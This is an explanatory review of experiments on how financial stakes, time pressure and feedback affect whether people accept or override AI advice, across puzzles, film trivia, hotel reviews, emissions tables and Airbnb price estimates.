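In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback in the main part of the study, and people still accepted fewer wrong suggestions when offered 50 cents than when offered 1 cent. So the bonus may have had some effect in Study 3 as well.

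An experiment with four groups (bonus, feedback, both and neither) would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. The existing data could also help, because nobody had received feedback when they answered their first puzzle. A difference between the groups on that puzzle would therefore come mostly from the bonus. The main published comparisons combine all the puzzles, so they don't show this difference.

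The distinction matters because few decisions outside a laboratory come with immediate feedback. A tenant who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer about a lease may not find out until the landlord demands another month's rent. If feedback caused most of the increase in overrides in Study 3, higher stakes alone will protect the tenant less than the doubled override rate suggests. The stakes in the experiment were also low, at $1.40 plus the lottery for a perfect score. Dolan reports that the researchers next plan to study cognitive surrender in medicine, law and education, where more depends on the answer.

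### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 made deliberation harder instead of more rewarding. Its 485 participants also had the assistant on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered the score without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%, and the score with it from 51.9% to 38.9%.

People with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the assistant on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people with unlimited time. They did not follow its wrong answers more often (72.3% against 74.6%). They followed its right answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%), although the data don't reliably show that the limit affected right and wrong advice differently. Typing a question and reading the reply can use up much of the 30 seconds, and the researchers counted a puzzle as wrong if the time ran out, so some people may have meant to accept the advice but been too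 slow.

The time limit also made it harder to replace a bad answer with a good one. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure who consulted the assistant when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one in 6% of cases. In another 14%, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. For people with the bonus and feedback, the figures were 37% and about 5%. A high override rate is therefore a much poorer guide to accuracy when people have no time to work out an alternative.

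Shaw and Nave emphasise that the assistant can reduce the effect of time pressure. Among people who used it at most once, the time limit cut the score from 51.5% to 34.0%. Among those who used it at least twice, the score fell only from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. If right and wrong advice are weighted equally, these frequent users scored about 42% under the limit, higher than people who mostly worked alone. People chose how often to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the acceptance rule predicts the same advantage. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people working alone were right about a third of the time and the assistant was right about half the time, so people who couldn't check its answers did better by accepting them.

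## Film questions and the option to say "I don't know"

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can sometimes say "I don't know" instead of coming up with a better one. The tenant can say this to the flatmates and ask the landlord. Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people got their puzzles right, so their data can't show how many would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five online experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer any of them. People with access to an AI hardly ever declined, although its advice was almost always wrong. Small payments for accuracy made them more careful, but still far less careful than people who had no AI.

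### Questions chosen to defeat the AI

When an AI is usually right, following it is often the best choice, so it is hard to tell whether people who follow it have stopped judging for themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore wanted questions on which the AI's advice would be bad. They chose minor visual details from films, because language models learn mostly from text and people rarely write about such details. They asked, for example, what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo* and what vehicle a woman called Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun.

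In the first experiment, participants who asked for advice got a live reply from the model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, they saw one of three replies the researchers had saved for each question. The paper calls these 18 replies incorrect, but two of them (a green turtle and a white football kit) match its list of accepted answers, so someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 11%.

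The researchers argue that because the advice was so poor, people who stopped answering "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but these participants, like Shaw and Nave's, may have expected it to be as good as other chatbots, and the published procedure includes no feedback that would have corrected them. A few replies contained warning signs. One wrongly listed Monica Bellucci as Monica, who is played by Paola Cortellesi, but only people who knew the film would have noticed.

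### Declining as a measure

The idea of studying what people choose not to answer comes from memory research. Koriat and Goldsmith (*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, 1996) reported that people give more accurate accounts when free to withhold information than when they must answer everything, although they usually report less. Both effects depend on how much people gain from being accurate and, as Koriat and Goldsmith stress, on how well they can judge their own knowledge.

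In the film experiments, participants typed their answers and two of the researchers sorted them by hand, counting "I don't know", blanks and random typing as declining, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. In Study 1a, with 314 people, those without the AI declined 36% of the questions and those who could consult it declined 6%. Study 1b repeated the experiment with saved replies and 310 new people, who declined 44% without the AI and 3% with it. No money depended on the answers in either study.

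People who choose "I don't know" are not always in doubt. *Measuring the reliability of proxy respondents in behavioural assessments*, which concerns people who answer on behalf of patients, warns that unmotivated respondents may use "I don't know" as an "easy out". The option can also hide partial knowledge, a concern that *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option* raises about tests of autism knowledge. Someone may have ruled out several answers and still decline to pick one.

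People may have declined to answer less often with the AI partly because copying its answer takes little effort. Without the AI, leaving the box blank is easiest, but with it, copying is nearly as easy. Some people may therefore have switched from skipping the question to copying the reply without feeling any more or less sure. This is unlikely to explain most of the drop, though, because people without the AI declined no less often, and if anything more often, when the researchers began paying for right answers.

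### Ten cents either way

In Studies 2 to 4, about half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The rest had no money at stake. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, or 20*p* − 10. This is positive only if *p* is above 50%, so people should answer when they are more than 50% sure and otherwise decline.

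With a reward *g* and a penalty *b*, as in the acceptance rule, the threshold for answering is b/(g + b). Raising both to ten dollars would leave it at 50%. It exceeds 50% only when the penalty is larger than the reward, so a person who would lose nine times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one should be 90% sure before answering.

Study 2 had 812 participants. The researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and asked people after each question how confident they were. The stakes had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer, which went from 17% to 21% without the AI and from 1% to 2% with it.

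| | Average confidence (out of 100) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 30 | 28% |
| No AI, stakes | 38 | 33% |
| AI, no stakes | 76 | 10% |
| AI, stakes | 74 | 17% |

People without the AI were, on average, about as confident as they should have been. People with it were far too confident. Under the payment scheme, someone who is 74% sure ought to answer, so most of these people may have been following the 50% rule correctly from a badly mistaken estimate of their chances. Stakes can make people hold back only if they feel some doubt. (The averages may conceal a minority who did feel doubt and answered anyway.)

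Having money at stake did make people consult the AI less often. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when no money was at stake.

### What the advice cost

Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people in Study 2 had forgotten about the payments, and that rating their confidence had encouraged them to guess. In Study 3, with 843 new participants, they dropped the ratings and showed a reminder of the payments with every question. This time the stakes cut requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. The table gives the results as shares of all six questions. The last column applies the payment scheme to every group, including the two that had no money at stake.

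| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% | −1.3 cents |
| No AI, stakes | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% | −0.5 cents |
| AI, no stakes | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% | −7.7 cents |
| AI, stakes | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% | −6.0 cents |

With money at stake, people who had the AI lost about 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over the six questions. People without it lost about half a cent a question, or 3 cents in all. Both groups would have done better to decline every question. People with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got 17% of those right, while people without it answered 59% and got 45% of those right.

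Among people without the AI, the stakes mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". The share of right answers barely changed, which makes sense because people can't work out a detail like the colour of a turtle by thinking harder. Among people with the AI, the stakes reduced wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, with right answers and "I don't know" each making up roughly half of the difference. The increase in right answers still made up for only about a third of the drop caused by access to the AI.

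Without stakes, people with the AI did almost exactly as badly as if they had copied every reply, which would have cost 7.8 cents a question. The researchers infer that some people gave up right answers they knew or could have reached. That is probably true, but the grading was generous to vague guesses. For the question about Monica's vehicle, "a car" counted as right, so someone with no idea could score by typing that but not by copying "Fiat 500" from the AI. Some of the lost answers would therefore have been lucky guesses.

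### A prediction that failed

Before Study 2, the researchers preregistered a prediction that stakes would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when they had the AI. They expected people working alone to decline more often when mistakes cost money, and people with the AI to show a smaller increase because a fluent answer would be too tempting.

Three studies failed to confirm that the AI weakens the effect of stakes on declining to answer. Without the AI, the stakes raised the rate of declining by 4, 9 and 5 percentage points in Studies 2, 3 and 4. With the AI, they raised it by less than 1 point in Study 2 and by 6 points in each of the others. None of the three differences was statistically significant, and the one in Study 4 was in the opposite direction. The average difference suggests that the AI reduced the effect by about 2 points, give or take about 4, so a moderate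 reduction is still possible. The result also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In Study 3, the stakes made declining more than four times as common among people with the AI, but only about 1.3 times as common among those without it.

Most of the gap remained when money depended on the answers in Study 3. People with the AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it.

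### Advice that nobody requested

Search engines now often display an AI-written answer whether or not the user wants one. Study 4 copied this arrangement. Its 853 participants got the same questions and payments as those in Study 3, but participants in the AI groups saw an AI reply next to every question without asking for it.

The results hardly changed. Without stakes, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't see it. With stakes, the figures were 7% and 39%. The stakes doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the advice, and left it at 27% among the others. One sentence in the paper wrongly says the improvement occurred where advice was unavailable, which contradicts the paper's own figures.

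Study 4 also helps to explain Study 3, where people could protect themselves by not asking for advice. The stakes in Study 3 reduced requests from 88% of the questions to 76%. People who see no advice often decline to answer, so the drop in requests alone could account for most of the extra declining. In Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice, but the stakes increased declining and right answers by at least as much as in Study 3. Some people must therefore have rejected, or at least ignored, an answer already on the screen.

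Marcoccia and colleagues contrast the AI's influence with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* (2026), Capraro said the new result looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The comparison is loose because people can move partway towards someone else's estimate of a price, but not partway between answers such as "cat" and "monkey". Many participants also had no view of their own to defend, since people without the AI often declined to answer.

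### Small payments and better models

A perfect score was worth 60 cents, on top of a basic payment of £0.30. The researchers don't say whether losses came out of the basic payment. If they didn't, people who expected to get more answers wrong than right had nothing to lose by guessing, and the incentive to decline to answer was weaker than the 50% rule implies. Larger sums, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have had more effect. The researchers see a parallel with older findings that accountability reduces overreliance on automated aids, but they did not test it.

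The experiments also didn't record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere, though they were online and could have searched for a picture of the turtle. Someone who rejected the advice and answered correctly may have remembered the answer, guessed it or looked it up, so we can't tell whether the stakes led to more checking or only to less trust.

All six questions were about films, but the researchers see no reason why the effect should be limited to them. They think it comes from having a fluent answer available, whatever the subject. Still, film trivia may be a weak test of caution. Few people mind being wrong about it, and unlike the tenant, who has a lease to read, people who have not seen the film have nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

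The study's biggest limitation is how inaccurate its AI was. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three newer models in July 2026, and all three got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong but did much better on the rest. Judged by the paper's list of accepted answers, the sample replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were right on five of the six questions. A participant who copied either model would have earned 40 cents instead of losing money, and one who said "I don't know" would have given up nearly 7 cents a question on average. Nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, but if they do, they would often be better off.

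## Hotel reviews with pay deducted for mistakes

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI's verdict to help them. For some of the reviews, they lost 80 cents for every mistake. Unlike the people who answered the film questions, they could not avoid the penalty by saying "I don't know".

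The paper has three versions, and its conclusion reversed between the first and second. In October 2024, Haduong and Smith reported that higher stakes improved the use of AI advice among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In February 2025, they reported a new experiment with 302 people from Prolific, a similar website, and found that pressure mostly worsened the use of advice. The third version, from August 2025, revises the statistics for the same 302 people.

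Since both the workers and the experiment changed, we can't tell which change reversed the result. Haduong and Smith seem to have abandoned the first finding. They don't mention it in the third version, where they present the idea that financial pressure improves the use of advice as a hypothesis that the new data contradict. The first result was probably never very strong, since it reversed with a new sample, and the same caution applies to the second.

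### Judging each review twice

The genuine reviews came from travel websites, and paid Mechanical Turk workers wrote the fake ones. All the reviews praised the hotel. Participants began with two practice reviews, one with a wrong AI verdict, which showed them that the AI could make mistakes. They then judged 24 reviews without feedback. For each one, they first decided alone whether it was genuine, then saw the AI's verdict and either confirmed or changed their decision.

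The AI was a simple program that classifies 86% of such reviews correctly. Haduong and Smith picked the 24 reviews so that the program was right on only half of them, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

Everyone worked under three payment schemes, with eight reviews in each and the schemes in random order:

- In the baseline scheme, a right answer earned 50 cents.
- Under payment pressure, a right answer earned 50 cents and a wrong one cost 80 cents.
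- Under time pressure, a right answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

In the terms of the acceptance rule, the deduction raised the stakes (g + b) from 50 cents to $1.30. The baseline stakes were not low, because 50 cents was the *large* bonus in the maze experiment. The deduction also made the task a losing game for most people. Someone who is right 55% of the time gains 27.5 cents per review on average and loses 36, and they would need to be right about 62% of the time to break even. (Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone $20 an hour and topped up the pay of anyone who fell short, so participants who kept this in mind had less to fear.)

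The participants were also divided into three groups of about 100, based on the explanation that came with the verdict. One group got no explanation. Another saw the review with highlights on the words that the program associated with genuine or fake reviews. These highlights were often unhelpful, since the program counted even the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review. The third group read a short justification by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT which verdict to defend, so it gave reasons for the wrong verdicts too.

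### Errors corrected and right answers kept

Haduong and Smith used two measures of how well people used the advice. The first is how often people switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong about a review and the AI was right. A low score indicates underreliance. The second is how often people kept the right answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. A low score here indicates overreliance.

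Because there are only two possible answers, both measures cover only reviews on which the person and the AI disagreed. Suppose someone can't tell good advice from bad and switches in 30% of disagreements. They will correct 30% of their errors and keep 70% of their right answers. If pressure only made them more willing to switch, the first share would rise and the second would fall by the same amount. If both shares fall, the person has become worse at choosing when to switch.

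The table shows how the two shares changed when mistakes cost 80 cents, compared with the baseline.

| Explanation | Own errors corrected | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | little change | fell by about 6% |
| Highlighted words | rose | little change |
| Written by ChatGPT | fell by about 5% | fell by about 8% |

Only the 8% fall is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In each scheme, each person contributed only about two reviews to each measure, because the AI was right on four of the eight reviews and people were initially wrong on about half of those four.

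The group with ChatGPT's explanations had also done unusually well in the baseline scheme. If that was partly luck, any comparison with that result would make pressure look harmful.

Haduong and Smith also fitted regression models that account for participants' age, education, trust in AI and attitude to risk. In these models, pressure was associated with keeping about 15% fewer right answers and with about 3% lower accuracy. It had no clear effect on how many errors people corrected. But the models combine payment pressure and time pressure in one variable, so they can't show that the deduction alone did any harm.

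People who trusted the AI more corrected fewer of their own errors by following it and kept more of their right answers when it disagreed with them. One would expect the opposite, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the other results.

The evidence against the time limit is stronger. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, both shares fell significantly. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, so they rushed despite having time to spare. Haduong and Smith think anxiety made them rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted that they "just went with it". But people who rely more on it should correct more of their own errors, and these people corrected fewer. It seems more likely that haste made their switching more haphazard. The 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzles didn't make people follow wrong advice more often either.

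### Trying harder with nothing to go on

The threat of losing 80 cents made people try harder. They spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice. These figures are approximate at best, since Haduong and Smith also give the time per review as about 30 seconds both with and without the deduction. As with the students in Nairobi, the extra time helped little, and final accuracy was about 55% under both schemes.

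The likely reason is that people are very bad at judging whether a review is genuine, which can't be determined from the text alone. In earlier research, people without advice were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Haduong and Smith chose the task partly because accuracy was so low, so that participants' skill would not obscure the effect of the advice.

When participants described their methods, 24 said they looked at grammar, typos and punctuation, and 23 said they looked at how specific the review was. Eight tried to sense human emotion in the text, apparently because they assumed that a machine had written the fakes. People had written all the fakes, so any extra effort spent looking for signs of a machine was misdirected.

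Participants also had little to gain from choosing well between the AI's advice and their own judgment. Even at the higher stakes, a person who was right 54% of the time and ignored an AI that was right 50% of the time would earn only about 5 cents more per review than someone who always followed its advice.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had already found that paying for good work improves work on some tasks but not others. They offered Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents for a task that involved no AI, plus a dollar if the work was good enough. They also checked whether workers who got no bonus did better work when they spent longer on it.

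| Task | Each extra minute, without a bonus | Effect of offering the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing 20 pairs of pictures | 0.17 more right answers | More right answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No clear difference | No clear difference |

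Ho and colleagues call the first two tasks "effort-responsive", meaning people can do better on them by trying harder. The handwriting was so easy that workers got 95% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. The accented speech is more like the hotel reviews. Workers got only about 75% of the words right, but replaying a word they can't make out may not help.

This is a correlation across four tasks, and workers who take longer may also be more careful or skilled in other ways. Still, it fits the experiments with AI advice fairly well. Money reduced overreliance in the mazes, where people can spot a bad path by looking carefully, but did little to improve accuracy on the hotel reviews.

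It explains why the deduction didn't help, but not why it would do harm. Haduong and Smith suspect that the fear of losing money made people more sceptical of ChatGPT's rather generic reasons. Scepticism could explain why the group facing deductions corrected fewer errors, but not why they also gave up more of their right answers, since a sceptic should have kept them. The harm may be partly due to chance.

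### A bonus for checking company figures

A much larger experiment used a task on which people could check at least some of the advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 American online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure supposedly from an AI, such as a company's emissions from a certain source in 2020, and participants had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures and planted the errors.

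Each person checked ten tables. The results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Just before starting, half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of 75 pence, on top of the £1.95 everyone got. The offer made no meaningful difference. Participants with the chance of a bonus rejected slightly more figures but were no more accurate. The study had so many participants that it would probably have detected a large effect.

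Beck and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null result. People may have been doing their best already, and some sent messages saying how interesting they found the work. The bonus may also have been too small or seemed too hard to win. For someone with an average chance of winning, it was worth only 7.5 pence for the whole task, and Ho and colleagues found that a bonus of 5 cents had little effect even on proofreading. The null result therefore applies mainly to small, unlikely rewards.

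The task may also have been too hard in places. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of error:

- When the AI's figure had a wrong digit, people caught the error 82% of the time.
- When the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, they caught it about 77% of the time.
- When the figure broke one of the rules for what counts as a valid answer, they caught it only 31% of the time, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

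For another table, the AI's figure was right, but people had to know two ways to account for emissions from electricity to see why. Only 21% accepted the figure.

If the idea of effort-responsive tasks is right, a bonus should help people catch wrong digits, which takes only a second look, but do little for errors that take expertise to spot. The published results combine the bonus's effect across all the tables, so they don't test this prediction. In a simple comparison, people who spent longer on the task were no more accurate. In a model that accounted for other differences between people, they were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

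A small change in effort had a clearer effect than the money. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra typing made people reject fewer figures, which is consistent with avoiding work. But they rejected fewer right figures as well as fewer wrong ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In the simple comparison, it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for those who only had to mark errors.

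People's attitudes to AI also predicted their accuracy better than the bonus did. Nearly half the participants had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them missed fewer errors. This is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

### A trial with three sizes of penalty

Neither of these experiments varied the size of the penalty on a task where effort clearly helps. A trial by researchers at Clemson University should come closer. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a plan, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, to have 400 people count objects in pictures like those websites use to screen out bots. Despite the title, only the penalties differ between participants, and everyone has the same time limit. The researchers scheduled the trial to end on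 7 October 2026 and have posted no results.

Participants earn 25 cents for a right answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one, depending on their group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so someone who always accepts its answer earns an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per picture. Even with the largest penalty, accepting the answer pays better than leaving the question blank, but a person who counts accurately should earn more.

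Participants do one round of 30 pictures with access to the AI and one without. In the round with access, they choose whether to look at the AI's answer, and the software records separately whether they look and whether they click a button to use it. They also estimate the AI's accuracy and their own, the two quantities treated as known in the acceptance rule.

Before a third round, participants state the most they would pay to have the AI again. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky predict that people will pay more when the penalty is larger. People who think the AI improves their accuracy have reason to do so, because each mistake it prevents saves them more money, but people who know they count better than the AI do not. Comparing the first two rounds should show whether larger penalties make people count more carefully, judge the AI's answers better, or both.

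## Price estimates under fixed, performance and tournament pay

The AI that judged the hotel reviews was right on only half of them, so people lost little by ignoring it. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pay with an algorithm that was far better at the task than the participants. Almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Those whose pay depended on their estimates spent longer on them and followed the algorithm more. Two older experiments had found nearly the opposite. In those, people who could earn money for accuracy abandoned a good rule and did worse.

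### Three kinds of pay and three kinds of advice

Each of the 1,489 participants priced ten apartments, using a photo, a description, review scores and a map. Some earned a fixed amount, others earned more for more accurate estimates (performance pay), and the rest were paid by tournament, based on how they did compared with other participants.

About a third of the people in each pay scheme worked without advice. Another third saw a price from an AI trained on thousands of Vienna listings. It used facts such as the number of beds, the district and the average rating, but not the photo. The last third saw advice from an AI that the researchers described as also drawing on five people with experience of pricing apartments in the city. People in both advice groups made an estimate alone, then saw the AI's price and gave a final estimate.

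### How to calculate weight on advice

People can move part of the way towards a suggested price, so researchers can't simply count how often they accept it. Instead they calculate the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses €60, the algorithm suggests €100, and they settle on €70. They have moved €10 of a possible €40, so the weight is 25%. Staying at €60 would give 0%, and copying the algorithm would give 100%. A few people move away from the advice, which Greiner and colleagues count as 0% in their main analysis, or overshoot it, which they count as 100%. If the first guess already equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

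The best weight to give advice depends on who is more accurate. Two equally good judges who make unrelated mistakes should average their estimates, giving each a weight of 50%. In the apartment experiment, Greiner and colleagues calculated which mixture of a participant's first guess and the AI's advice best predicted the true prices. It was roughly 0.85 times the advice plus 0.05 times the guess, so the advice should have received about 94% of the weight. The guesses added almost nothing to the prediction, even though participants could see the photo and the algorithm could not.

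For people on fixed pay with the ordinary AI, the researchers' baseline estimates of the weight people actually gave its advice range from about 30% to 55%, depending on the model. So most people probably relied on the AI far too little.

### More time and more reliance

The table compares people on performance or tournament pay with people who had the same kind of advice but fixed pay. The weights are averages over the ten apartments.

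| Advice | Pay | Extra time on the first guess | Extra weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Performance | 3 seconds | – |
| None | Tournament | 4 seconds | – |
| AI | Performance | 7 seconds | 10 points |
| AI | Tournament | 5 seconds | 6 points |
| AI with human experts | Performance | 4 seconds | 5 points |
| AI with human experts | Tournament | 4 seconds | 2 points |

The effects are clearest for the ordinary AI, where performance and tournament pay each add about 11 points if the researchers leave the extreme weights as they are.

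People on fixed pay spent about 6 seconds less on their first guess when they were going to get advice, presumably because they knew help was coming. Performance pay roughly offset that difference, but the extra effort soon faded. Across all kinds of advice, performance pay added about 15 seconds on the first apartment and only 3 seconds on each of the last five. Its effect on reliance faded less. With the ordinary AI, performance pay added 14 points to the weight people gave its advice on the first apartment and 9 points on the last five.

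Nearly all the extra time came before people saw the advice, and they spent at most about a second longer on the final estimate. Their longer first attempts were clearly more accurate in only one group, the people on performance pay who expected advice from the AI with human experts. Incentive pay made people work harder at something they were bad at, but it also made them more willing to take help. Puzzling over a price for longer may have made them realise how little they knew about it. Or perhaps people on fixed pay had no reason to change a number they had already typed in.

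In a questionnaire afterwards, people on performance or tournament pay reported using the ordinary AI's advice more than people on fixed pay did, by about 8 points from a baseline of 47, but rated it as barely more credible. They reported using the rest of the listing just as much.

The results are encouraging about overconfidence, which can in theory lead people with more at stake to reject good advice. Greiner and colleagues classed about two-thirds of the people who got advice as overconfident. Performance pay raised the weight these people gave to the ordinary AI by 8 points, compared with 15 points for everyone else. (The gap between the two groups could be due to chance.)

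Mentioning human experts added about 5 points of weight among people on fixed pay and almost none among people on performance pay. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman found a similar pattern with the exam proposal, where the source mattered mainly to students who had nothing at stake. The comparison is tentative, though, because the difference between the pay schemes was statistically clear only on the first apartment.

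### Little gain in accuracy

*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early summary of the experiment, reported that incentives improved performance both with and without advice. The abstract of the published article reports only that they increased effort and reliance. The final analysis showed that the algorithm's advice reduced errors by more than half, but neither performance pay nor tournament pay reliably reduced errors further among people who had the advice. Tournament pay did reduce errors among people without advice, mostly on the early apartments, but its average effect was about a quarter as large as that of the advice.

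Relying more on the algorithm improved people's estimates so little, even though it was much more accurate than they were, because 10 points of weight is a small change. For the person who guessed €60 when the algorithm suggested €100, it moves the final estimate only €4 closer to the algorithm's. First guesses varied so much from person to person that an improvement of this size is hard to detect. Greiner and colleagues checked this by recalculating the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice that group's average weight. In this recalculation, performance pay reduced errors by a small but statistically significant amount, and tournament pay still had no clear effect.

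### Trying to beat a good rule

Greiner and colleagues compare their result with *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986). Camerer and Hogarth describe one of that paper's experiments in their review of 74 studies, *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (1999). Participants saw the grades of 20 students and had to predict which had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula for predicting this from the grades, told them it was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat.

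Participants who earned nothing for accuracy generally used the formula, and 66% of their predictions were right. Those who could earn 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it, and 63% of their predictions were right.

Trying harder could have this effect if it led people to overrule the formula more often. Someone who applies the formula to all 20 students gets 14 right on average. Each time they overrule it without knowing anything that it leaves out, they have a 70% chance of turning a right prediction into a wrong one and a 30% chance of doing the opposite, so they lose 0.4 right predictions on average. Someone who overrules it for two students would therefore get 66% right on average, and someone who does so for three or four would get about 63%. To produce this difference, the money need only have prompted each person to overrule the formula once or twice more.

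A formula that is right 70% of the time is wrong about six students in 20, and a person who wants the money will try to work out which six. If the grades don't reveal them, guessing can only make the person less accurate, so someone with nothing to gain can do better by accepting the six mistakes.

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found the same result when people predicted bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Camerer and Hogarth connect both results to many studies in which experts in law, medicine and psychiatry predicted less accurately than simple formulas did. In their view, effort improves performance only if people have the skills for the task, and people who lack those skills may do worse when they try harder.

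These older findings are not especially strong. A difference of 3 percentage points is small, and the honours experiment did not measure effort directly. Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the studies in which incentives did harm to be controversial, and suggested trying to replicate them first.

### Why pay had opposite effects

People are much more used to algorithms now than they were in 1986. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that people already use algorithms in place of travel agents, film critics and clothing stylists, and they found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Familiarity could explain why people today start with more trust in an algorithm, but not why money would then increase their reliance on it. The participants in Vienna also evidently had some reservations, since those on fixed pay gave the advice more weight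 when they thought human experts had contributed.

Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about algorithms. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than other people, and were less accurate as a result. The apartment experiment's results on this point were mixed. Performance pay had a smaller effect on people with Airbnb experience than on those without it (8 points versus 14), but a larger effect on people who were more familiar with the task than on those who were less familiar (13 points versus 6).

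The form of the answer probably made some difference. To use their own judgement about honours, people have to contradict the formula outright, and they lose accuracy whenever they do so without good reason. With a price, they can move most of the way to the algorithm's figure and still feel that they have contributed. They also have no definite set of mistakes to look for, because nobody expects a price estimate to be exact, whereas the researchers in the honours experiment had in effect told participants that there were about six mistakes.

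Feedback could have the same effect as that announcement. Arkes and colleagues found that people predicted less accurately when they learned the outcome after each prediction. A wrong prediction looks like a reason to change method, even if no better method exists. Feedback is more useful when there is a trick to learn, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Greiner and colleagues seem to have given no feedback between apartments, since their published screenshots don't include any. If so, their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake.

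Another possibility is that pay pushed people away from the easiest option. In the honours experiment, the easiest option was to apply the formula. In the apartment experiment, participants had already entered their own price, so the easiest option was to leave it alone. If people with nothing to gain tend to settle for the easiest option, pay would lead some of them to overrule the formula in one experiment and move towards the algorithm's price in the other. Researchers could test this conjecture by showing people the algorithm's price before they make any estimate. Copying that price would then be easiest, so if the conjecture is right, pay should reduce reliance on the algorithm.

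### When a careful person should defer

In the maze experiments, people with more money at stake rejected more wrong suggestions, but the honours experiment shows why it can be a mistake to treat rejection as a sign of careful thought. The participants who could earn money probably thought harder about each student and certainly acted more independently, but they would have done better to just apply the formula. Under the acceptance rule, too, a person should follow a more accurate adviser however much is at stake. Some people reject good advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting to look competent, and it is hard for an observer to distinguish them from people who have found a real error.

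The algorithm in the apartment experiment was good throughout, so greater reliance on it isn't proof of good judgement either. People on performance pay may have recognised its quality, or they might have moved just as far towards a bad one. Greiner and colleagues told participants about the listings behind the algorithm and the facts it used, which gave them some reason to trust it. An experiment that varied both pay and the algorithm's accuracy would show whether people use such information. If performance pay improves their judgement of advice, they should rely more on a good algorithm and less on a poor one.

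## A bonus for answering without the AI

In the apartment experiment, performance pay rewarded an accurate estimate however a person reached it, and most pay schemes do the same. Holstein and colleagues argue that this draws people towards accepting AI advice, because someone who copies a right answer earns as much as someone who works it out, with less effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, they tested a bonus that people could earn only by choosing to solve the problem themselves. People accepted far fewer of the AI's answers outright, but the evidence that their decisions improved is much weaker than the published statistics suggest.

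### How large the bonus should be

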